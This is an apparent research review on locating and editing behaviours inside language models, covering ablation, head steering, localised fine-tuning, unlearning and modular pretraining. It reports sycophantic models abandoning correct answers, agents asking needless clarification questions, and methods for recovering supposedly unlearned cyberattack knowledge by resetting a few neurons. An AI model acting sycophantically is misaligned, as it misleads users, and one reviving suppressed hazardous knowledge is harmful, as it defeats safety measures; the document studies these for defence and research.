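All these shares are well above Goodfire's 7.8%. Part of the difference arises because Goodfire did not remove any neurons from the model's shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, but needs only 12% if all the neurons are ranked together and the strongest are kept. Routing tokens to experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm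 made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did.

Neither set of figures measures how many neurons govern a behaviour. The ablation uses a new set for every token, so a neuron among the strongest 8% on one token may be irrelevant on the next, and over a long answer the sets can add up to a large part of the network. Loss also depends on everything the model has to get right about the next token, including grammar, topic and spelling. A model might need 286,000 neurons to write a sentence of medical advice while a single neuron controls whether the advice appears. Neither the rising count in larger models nor the falling share therefore shows whether a few neurons can control a behaviour.

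We can conclude that a few neurons control a behaviour only if the same neurons work across many prompts and over whole answers. Ernst and colleagues used DSI for both one-word answers and open-ended writing, which allows a rough comparison. In the writing test, AxBench, Gemma-2 models had to include a given concept in their replies to ordinary instructions, with 500 concepts per model. A language model rated each reply for presence of the concept, instruction-following and fluency, and a zero on any of these made the whole score zero.

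The one-word tasks often needed 4 to 32 coordinates, but matching the best dense methods at steering the writing took about 1,000. The score declined with fewer, although 64 coordinates still matched some of the older dense methods. Many of the coordinates were not specific to one concept. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that the larger model expressed well with 256 coordinates each, and found 81 coordinates that appeared in more than 80% of the sets. They suggest that these support the expression of concepts in general. The other coordinates carried some information about the particular concept, since related concepts tended to have overlapping sets.

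## Retraining or editing only the selected components

Steering and scaling take place while the model runs, so the company serving the model has to run extra code, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the original behaviour. A change stored in the weights goes wherever they go. For the simplest interventions the conversion is exact. Let $r$ be a head's output, $W_O$ its slice of the output matrix, $\alpha$ a scaling factor and $v$ a fixed steering vector:

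$$(\alpha r)\,W_O = r\,(\alpha W_O), \qquad (r+v)\,W_O = r\,W_O + v\,W_O$$

A developer can scale a head by multiplying its output weights by $\alpha$, and can replace steering with a constant, $vW_O$, that the layer adds to the residual stream. Both changes apply to every prompt. Changing a behaviour only in certain circumstances usually takes training, because some weights have to be adjusted to detect them.

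Training only the selected components leaves fewer weights to learn, which should reduce the number of examples needed. It should also do less damage elsewhere because the other components keep their weights, although later components still receive an altered residual stream.

### An offset for each head

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, replaced the averaged vectors of inference-time intervention with vectors learned by training. Their method has two steps, and the model's original weights stay frozen in both:

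1. Multiply each number in every head's output by a learned factor, with a penalty that keeps most factors close to 1. Select the 3% to 10% of heads whose factors moved furthest from 1.
2. Discard the factors and learn one offset vector for each selected head, which the model adds to that head's output at every token.

Training used at most 500 examples per task. The table gives average accuracy on three tasks: TruthfulQA, CLUTRR (reasoning about family relationships) and MQuAKE (reasoning from invented facts). All the methods altered 3% of heads.

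| Method | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.3 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| Inference-time intervention | 48.8 | 45.4 | 48.6 |
| Learned offsets, random heads | 68.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| Learned offsets, most accurate probes | 70.2 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| Learned offsets, LoFiT's heads | 72.2 | 73.7 | 74.2 |

Training the vectors mattered far more than choosing the heads, since training them on randomly chosen heads still gave almost nine-tenths of the gain. The second equation above helps to explain why. Each offset is the same for every prompt, so all the offsets in a layer add up to one constant vector, whatever the heads normally do. The choice of heads only limits the directions in which that vector can point.

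The choice of heads still made some difference. On TruthfulQA, using offsets on heads selected for another task lowered accuracy by up to 10 points, and in one model accuracy fell below the level reached with random heads. But on the family-relationship test, random heads did about as well as the heads LoFiT selected.

Yin and colleagues also compared LoFiT with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that freezes the model and learns a small correction to many of its weight matrices. In Llama 2-7B, with 10% of heads selected, LoFiT trained 12,000 parameters and LoRA trained 4.2 million. LoFiT's average score was slightly higher in both Llama models and slightly lower in Gemma. It did better than LoRA with 100 examples or fewer, but a little worse on common-sense and mathematics tests.

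Training the offsets on TruthfulQA had small side effects. A chat version of Llama 2-7B averaged 60.5% on three other question-answering tests, compared with 60.0% before training and 58.8% after LoRA. The side effects may be small more because few values were learned than because of where they were placed, since offsets on random heads use just as few.

### Retraining the heads behind sycophancy

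Training a head's own weights can do more than adding an offset, because it can change what the head attends to and copies. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this approach on models that give in when a user objects. One of these models, Llama-2-13B Chat, changed a right answer to a wrong one on 81% of questions when told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

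To find the heads, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output from a conversation in which the user agreed, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "Apologies" to "Yes". About 4% of heads had a noticeable effect, and mean-ablating the most important ones cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. The researchers then trained only the selected heads.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by fine-tuning only selected attention heads. In models whose heads share key and value weights, they froze those weights and trained only the query and output weights, which are specific to each head. They report that this reduced sycophancy at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. It also did little harm to arithmetic and coding, both of which ordinary fine-tuning damaged.

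*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reran the method as a baseline, training 32 of a model's 576 heads. Sycophancy fell from 24% to 3% on one test and from 26.6% to 19.0% in another comparison, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Zeroing the 32 heads reduced the preference for the sycophantic reply to 0.43, while zeroing 32 random heads left it at 0.59. This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to sycophancy, but testing whether they are the best heads to train would also require training random heads, as Yin and colleagues did.

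*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) applies the same idea to neurons. It trains a probe on sparse-autoencoder features to predict sycophancy, traces the probe's weights back to individual MLP neurons, and updates only the weights attached to those neurons. The method selects neurons because they help predict sycophancy, but *COMPASS* showed that prediction can be a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

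### Two adapters, five model families

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tested directly whether confining training to the place where a behaviour arises helps. They studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam might ask which draft the user means when there is only one.

In their test, the agent saw a one-line request and three items, and had to either act on an item or ask a question. Each request appeared twice with the same wording, once with items that made it clear and once with items that made it ambiguous. A rule-based program, given the right answer, took the place of a human supervisor. When the agent made a mistake, the program intervened and recorded the correct action. Two human annotators, one of them the first author, agreed closely with the program's verdicts.

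The study needed models that, when given clear requests, sometimes asked for clarification and sometimes acted. Only five of the 13 candidate families qualified. Four of them asked needlessly about 84% to 90% of the time, and Phi-4 did so about 36% of the time.

Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model was about to ask a question. At the token just before the reply, they moved the residual stream activation along the probe's direction, well past the value typical of acting. At the best layer, this turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. They tested random directions only with a milder version of the procedure, and these changed almost nothing. In that version, the probe's direction changed 12% to 20% of needless questions in four model families and 75% in Phi-4.

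In four model families, a second probe showed that the model usually represented the request as clear even when it asked for clarification. Changing that representation in the two families tested had almost no effect on whether the model asked. A fix that improved ambiguity detection would therefore have targeted something that already worked.

Steering worked in Qwen2.5-3B when the researchers applied it only if one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask a question. Over three runs of 200 episodes, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. To store the correction in the weights, the researchers then trained two LoRA adapters with the same data and settings. The "local" adapter could change only the layers around the place where steering worked (layers 24 to 31 in Qwen, 3.3 million trained weights), while the other could change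 every layer (15 million).

The data combined the supervisor's corrections with the model's own replies in episodes that had gone well. Before training, the researchers fixed four criteria that each adapter had to meet:

1. The supervisor has to intervene at most half as often.
2. The supervisor's burden falls by at least 50%.
3. The agent asks at most 10 fewer legitimate questions per 100 or so ambiguous requests.
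4. Its score on a 50-item test of general ability falls by at most 5 points.

The burden is $B = (W + 2I)/N$, where $W is the number of episodes the supervisor watched, $I$ is the number of interventions and $N$ is the total number of episodes. To meet a further criterion, the local adapter had to pass all four tests with at most a third as many trained weights as the other adapter, and either leave no greater burden or do less harm to legitimate questions and general ability.

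| Model | Local adapter: runs passed | Main failure | All-layer adapter: runs passed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | None | 0 of 3 | 11 to 14 fewer legitimate questions |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | Never asks | 1 of 1 | None |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 12 to 15 fewer legitimate questions | 3 of 3 | None |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 51 to 92 fewer legitimate questions | 2 of 3 | 15 fewer legitimate questions in one run |
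| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | Burden fell by only 28% and 49.5% in two runs | 3 of 3 | None |

In total, the local adapter passed in 4 of 13 runs and the all-layer adapter in 9. Qwen was the only model family where localisation clearly helped. On Qwen, the local adapter cut the burden by 84% to 86% and left general ability unchanged. It passed again when retrained with two different random seeds, though one of those runs was exactly at the limit for legitimate questions.

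In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, Qwen's all-layer adapter also caused the agent to repeat a question that the user had already answered. An earlier version of the test setup had produced the same fault in several models. In the two models rechecked, the fault disappeared once the prompt included the agent's previous question.

Phi-4's failures were partly due to how they were measured. It asked few needless questions to begin with, so most of its burden came from watching, and that burden fell only slowly as mistakes became rarer. Across all episodes, its failures fell by 61% to 91%.

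### Two rules that failed

After testing the first two model families, Zavattari and colleagues proposed a rule for predicting when the local adapter would perform better. The rule used a "style" direction, the difference between a model's activations when it is told always to ask and when it is told never to ask. In Qwen this direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction that governed asking (a cosine of 0.12), while in Gemma the two overlapped (0.52). Perhaps a narrow edit works only if the two directions are largely separate.

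OLMo-3 had the cleanest separation, 0.07, so by the researchers' rule the local adapter should have passed and the all-layer adapter should have asked too few legitimate questions, but the reverse happened. The researchers then noticed that steering worked best about halfway through OLMo-3, but nearly four-fifths of the way through Qwen and Gemma. Their second rule was that a local edit near the middle of a network would fail to preserve legitimate questions, perhaps because many later layers could undo it.

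Both rules correctly predicted that the local adapter would fail in Mistral-Nemo. They disagreed about Phi-4, and both were wrong about its first run, because legitimate questions survived but the burden did not fall enough. The researchers did not propose a third rule, following a stopping rule they had set in advance. The evidence against the second rule is weaker than that against the first, because Phi-4's second run lost 11 legitimate questions, just over the limit, as the second rule had predicted.

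One experiment in Gemma varied the width of the band of layers that an adapter could change. With three layers, the adapter could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned them as a crude rule never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only with 18 of the 26 layers. Retraining a small set of components may therefore be enough to change a model's behaviour, but not to teach it when the change should apply.

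These bands are much larger than a few heads or neurons. Qwen's band covers 8 of 36 layers, including every head and neuron in them. The two adapters differ in size as well as location, so Qwen's result could come from training fewer weights rather than the right ones. An adapter confined to eight other layers would distinguish these explanations. The tasks were also artificial, with only three items and one decision.

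### Unlearning that hides what a model knows

Removing knowledge is a harder test than changing a decision, because a model can stop giving an answer while still storing the knowledge behind it. Unlearning methods train a model to forget a chosen subject, such as how to attack computer systems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined published models trained to unlearn WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

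The researchers tested 23 unlearned models in two ways, according to a Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). In the usual test, the model gives the letter of the right option, and some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The second test removes the letters and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each answer. Here, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

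Comparing neurons before and after unlearning revealed two ways of hiding answers. Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, made cybersecurity text act like a trigger that disrupted the model's internal computation. Four others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) let the model compute the answer in its middle layers but suppressed it near the output. They raised the activations of neurons that fire on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of several hundred in TAR's case.

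The hidden answers were easy to recover. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations. This raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

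Earlier work had suggested the same thing without examining the network's internals. According to 凤凰网, Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that retraining a model on some of its supposedly deleted facts brought back others that it couldn't have inferred from them. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its original level.

These findings count against removing knowledge by editing a few components. A small edit can block an answer, but reversing the edit may restore it. Removing the fact itself takes a larger edit. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to alter between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact, and a hazardous subject contains thousands of facts. Many of those neurons also support harmless knowledge. When the researchers suppressed the neurons used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named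 Jorge Luis Borges instead.

Bair and colleagues tried to remove biological knowledge by switching off attention heads, but their one apparent success may have disrupted only the model's handling of multiple-choice questions. Ranking the full text of the answers would be a good way to check whether the knowledge remained.

Blocking answers can be enough when users reach a model only through a company's website or API, because they can't reset its neurons. It protects much less once the weights are public. The choice of components may also affect how well an edit lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning*, a 2025 ICML paper, reports large differences in robustness between edits trained on components found by different localisation methods.

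### Deciding in advance where a capability will form

All the methods so far have to work with whatever arrangement training produced. A developer can instead control where the model learns something, so that they can later remove that part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by changing the backward pass, which calculates how each training example adjusts the weights. The developer specifies which parts of the network may learn from each kind of data, and a mask blocks the gradient to the rest.

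*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) refined the idea as selective gradient masking. It divides the weights into $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, which the developer may later delete, and $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, an ordinary step of gradient descent becomes

$$\theta_{\text{retain}} \;\rightarrow\; \theta_{\text{retain}} - \eta\, g(x)\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{retain}}} \mathcal{L}(x)$$

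where $g(x)$ is 0 if the example $x$ belongs to the hazardous subject and 1 otherwise. Hazardous examples can therefore change only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$. On other examples, the method sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero in the forward pass, which trains the rest of the model to manage without it. After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero permanently.

The original form of gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations, which also disturbs the gradients that flow back to earlier layers. It still allows hazardous examples to update some of the weights they are not supposed to affect. Masking the gradients of the weights directly avoids both problems.

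The fullest measurements come from a successor, GRAM. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject beside the feed-forward block in every layer. The output is a sum over the modules that are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the main block, which is always on. Every other $E_i$ is the module for one subject, and $m_i$ is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. A single trained model can then serve biologists with the virology module on and everyone else with it off.

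Roland and colleagues measure performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. They first trained a model with 26 million weights on children's stories, treating four story topics as removable. They compared it with data filtering, which means training a separate model on data that excludes the removed topics.

| Data | GRAM | Data filtering |
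|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| One removed topic ("A Deadline or Time Limit") | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Stories on different topics have so much language in common that the filtered model scored 0.65 on the removed topic without ever seeing stories about it, so a ratio of 0.61 is not a sign of poor removal. General ability fell by the equivalent of losing 6% of the training, only slightly more than with filtering. This loss rose to about 12% in experiments with up to 20 removable topics.

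The team then trained models with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results were again close to those of data filtering. When the researchers tried to restore a removed subject by fine-tuning on 512 passages, GRAM resisted about as well as data filtering and much better than unlearning after training. The performance gap on removed subjects between GRAM and a model trained on everything widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

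GRAM deliberately doesn't confine sensitive knowledge entirely to its modules. In the 800-million-weight models, half of the batches of sensitive text also updated the shared weights. This improves performance on a subject when its module is on, but leaves more of that knowledge in the model when the module is off. Each module has 49 million weights, which is large compared with the components discussed so far. Anthropic, which has not applied the method to its Claude models, points out that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the largest models and that the evaluations measure text prediction instead of practical tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

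These methods are also hard to apply to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts in an existing mixture-of-experts model. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the removable experts were deleted. Masking stops the original experts from learning more about the subject, but it doesn't erase what they have already learned. The least knowledge remained when the researchers also applied unlearning to the original experts and routed relevant text to the removable ones.

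OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes every behaviour easier to locate without assigning any of them to particular components. Training forces most of the model's weights to zero, so each component connects to few others. On a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. These circuits were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, since ablating them severely impaired performance.

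In ordinary models, a single weight can take part in many circuits. Sparse training addresses this by leaving only a small number of weights, which form compact circuits, while the model keeps some language ability. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can make sense of many of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. OpenAI's researchers also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one, which could let developers study the sparse model while still using the ordinary one.

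## Whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located

Researchers often test where a behaviour is located by altering the components that seem responsible for it. If the behaviour changes as expected, they conclude that it is located in those components. The medical-advice example showed that this conclusion can be wrong, since steering head C stopped the advice even though the advice never depended on that head. Experiments on stored facts and on truthfulness suggest that this also happens in real models.

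### Tracing facts and editing them

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find where a language model stores a fact, and ROME, a way to rewrite the fact. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt and record the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
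2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token copy in the recorded outputs from a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those outputs carry.

ROME changes the second weight matrix of one feed-forward block. It adds a rank-one matrix (the product of one column and one row of numbers), chosen so that the subject's name leads to a new answer. Such an edit might make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, ROME edits layer 6 by default, because causal tracing gave the largest average effects in the early layers.

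Hase and colleagues checked whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If editing works by overwriting the stored fact, edits should score higher in layers where tracing finds more of that fact. But the correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most layers. The table shows how much of the variation in scores a regression could explain.

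| Information used to predict an edit's score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was almost as uninformative where success varied more. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The five versions included erasing a fact instead of replacing it, where knowing the fact's location might seem especially useful.

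Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing could be a good guide to where GPT-J normally carries a fact, but not to where an edit will work.

How well tracing predicts where edits will work varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33. These figures compare layers, not individual facts, so they are more like the averages used to choose ROME's default layer than like Hase and colleagues' test.

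Tracing can also give different locations for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such edits, traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three prompt wordings was used. This is a single example, and one of the wordings ("remains the most iconic structure in") doesn't clearly ask for a city.

Testing an intervention at low strength may predict its success better than knowing where the information is located. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to predict which interventions would change a chosen answer without damaging related ones. The best predictor was the model's response to a low-strength version of the intervention, while the location of the information was a weak predictor.

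### The best possible edit at a random head

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the same question about attention heads and a broader behaviour, truthfulness. They started from inference-time intervention, described earlier, and used Alpaca-7B and the TruthfulQA questions.

Their first comparison seemed to support localisation. They steered the 16 heads (of 1,024) with the most accurate probes, then 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored each set by multiplying the average truthfulness of the model's answers by their average informativeness. The selected heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

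However, this comparison varied both the heads and their steering vectors, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and calculate the vectors. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, the difference between its average outputs for the two is mostly noise, and steering pushes the head in a nearly arbitrary direction. The random heads may therefore have failed because their vectors were poor rather than because they were poor places to intervene.

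Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit that each set of heads allows. They turned TruthfulQA into pairs, each with a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, and used 6,560 of them to train the model to prefer the true answers. Let $\pi_0$ be the probability that the original model gives to an answer and $\pi$ the probability after the edit. The training method, called IPO, minimises

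$$\sum_i \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The logarithm measures how far the edit shifts the odds towards the true answer. Wang and Veitch train the edit to produce a fixed shift, set by $\tau$, instead of the largest possible one, which limits how much else changes. The target is to multiply the odds by $e^1$ (about 2.7) when $\tau = 0.5$ and by $e^5$ (about 148) when $\tau = 0.1$. They tried five values in this range.

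The edit is a rank-one change to the matrix that converts the heads' outputs into an update to the residual stream. Let $r$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end, and let $a$ and $b$ be two trained vectors. The layer's update changes as follows:

$$r\,W_O \;\rightarrow\; r\,W_O + (r \cdot a)\,b$$

This amounts to steering the layer along $b$ with a strength, $r \cdot a$, that varies with the text. But $b$ belongs to the layer as a whole, so the edit is not yet confined to particular heads. To confine it, Wang and Veitch built $b$ from short vectors $b_h$, one for each head, passed through that head's own slice of the output matrix:

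$$b = \sum_{h \in S} b_h\, W_O^{h}$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set of heads. For every other head, $b_h$ stays at zero throughout training.

As a benchmark, they first trained the edit with all the heads available. The resulting model was almost always both truthful and informative, a far better result than inference-time intervention gave. Restricting the edit to the 16 selected heads worked about as well, but edits at random heads were often just as good, even though the same random heads had done badly in the first comparison. Without the random-head results, the success at the selected heads would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located there.

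Editing sixteen heads might allow too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried editing single heads. Of 24 heads sampled at random, five matched the results of training with all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of Alpaca's heads would each be enough. The other 19 heads in the sample did not match full training, so location makes some difference, but probe accuracy did not identify the heads that worked. The probe-selected heads had a slight advantage only on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, not on what it writes.

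These edits are less local than they sound, because only $b$, which determines what the edit writes, is restricted, while $a$ still reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The edit can therefore change a head that has no information about truth by an amount that depends on heads that do. This can't fully explain why editing random heads works, because Yin and colleagues' offsets, which don't vary with the text, also worked well on random heads. The training and test questions also both come from TruthfulQA, so the edits may have partly taught the model a style of answer that scores well on that benchmark.

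The experiment covers only one behaviour in one model, but one counterexample is enough for Wang and Veitch's main point. An edit's success alone can't show that a behaviour is located at the edited heads, because an edit can work as well as any edit could at heads that are no better to edit than many others.

Random heads don't always work as well as selected ones. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) steered one to 12 heads in three vision-language models to help them judge the relative positions of objects. Steering heads selected by their causal effect raised accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points, and five draws of random heads did not reproduce the gains. But the experiment used the same steering method on both groups instead of searching for the best edit at each location, so it resembles Wang and Veitch's first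 comparison more than their second.

A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues point out that editing jointly tests whether the location is right and whether the rest of the network lets the change take effect.

### Several circuits for one task

Many locations can work because a network may have several routes to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, another OR gate. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If either unit alone is set to zero, the network still gives the right output for both inputs. A alone, B alone, and the two together therefore all pass a test of whether a circuit is sufficient. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

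A researcher can rule out B alone as the circuit by forcing A to 1 when the input is 0, because the output then changes to 1. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions they need to tell the routes apart.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 subnetworks that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each subnetwork could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in 536 ways. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, but was lower in networks trained on several logic functions at once. Language models learn many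 tasks, so we can infer little from these counts about how many circuits to expect in a language model.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found multiple circuits in GPT-2 that could complete the "Mary and John" sentences described earlier. They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each produced the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Across nine benchmark tasks, the overlap between pairs of circuits ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%.

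The low overlap is between connections, not between attention heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections but only 156 heads and feed-forward blocks. Mahale (2026) reports in *Explanation Multiplicity* that a random set of 1,000 connections touches all 156 components. Two circuits with over 1,100 connections each could therefore run through the same heads, so the result doesn't show that different heads can do the task.

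The circuits also shared a core of three connections, which form a path from the input to the output through one attention head. These three alone achieved 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who removed one connection at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task, although it did find good circuits once they separated the sentences by the order of the names. They still regard such circuits as meaningful and causally relevant, but see each as one of many ways the model can do the task.

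Which circuit researchers find also depends on how they search. Mahale applied 15,840 combinations of published settings to the same task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. Part of this variation came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in whether early, middle or late layers dominated, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore find some real structure, but a single result is weak evidence of where the behaviour is located.

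Yavuz found similar redundancy among neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). Yavuz was responding to an example in Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The study used three smaller models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied in their activations from the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

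Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. This pattern suggests that a group of neurons can look replaceable simply because the answer was easy to change, but it needs confirming because Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results.

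### Control without a unique location

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may welcome having several places to do it. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control a system. With several good locations, a developer can skip a long search or choose the location with the fewest side effects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Successful steering identifies a place where a concept can be controlled, but claiming that the model itself represents the concept there requires further evidence, such as the effect carrying over to other kinds of prompt.

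A successful edit does not by itself give a developer a reason to monitor the edited location. Suppose a company watches Alpaca's 16 probe-selected heads for signs of false answers. Wang and Veitch point out that changes at unrelated heads can also alter the model's truthfulness, so watching the 16 heads may miss those changes. To justify monitoring only those heads, the company would have to show that truthful answers depend on them. Probes on the heads might still detect falsehoods well, but the company would have to test the probes to show this, because a successful edit would not.

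A suppressed behaviour may also return through other components. If several sets of components can each produce it, blocking one leaves the others in place, as with GPT-2's backup name movers. Further training could also create a new set. Wang and Veitch made a model more truthful by training an edit at one ordinary head, so someone else might be able to reverse the change with an edit at a different head, though they did not test this.

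### Comparisons that a claim about location needs

To show that a location is special, researchers have to compare it with random locations that they have edited equally well. They have to train the edits at all locations on the same data, with the same objective and the same amount of tuning. Otherwise, a difference in results may reflect the quality of the edits rather than their location, as in Wang and Veitch's first comparison.

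The comparison is simpler for ablation because there is no vector to optimise. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) selected five heads in GPT-2 small using 100 examples of a word-copying task and tested them on another 100. Zeroing one of these heads reduced the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with 3% for random heads and 5% for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of heads had as large an effect.

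Ablating the heads did harm copying, but Huang could not show that the effect was specific to copying. Ablating them also affected simple sums, and the extra harm to copying was not clearly greater than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the effect did appear specific. Huang also found a mistake in an existing program for ablating heads, which zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the heads together. None of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the corrected version's top five.

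Comparing a group of components with random ones doesn't reveal whether the group has much to do with the content of an answer. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal weakened its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supply something the model needs for this kind of question, but there is no sign that they carry the name of the capital.

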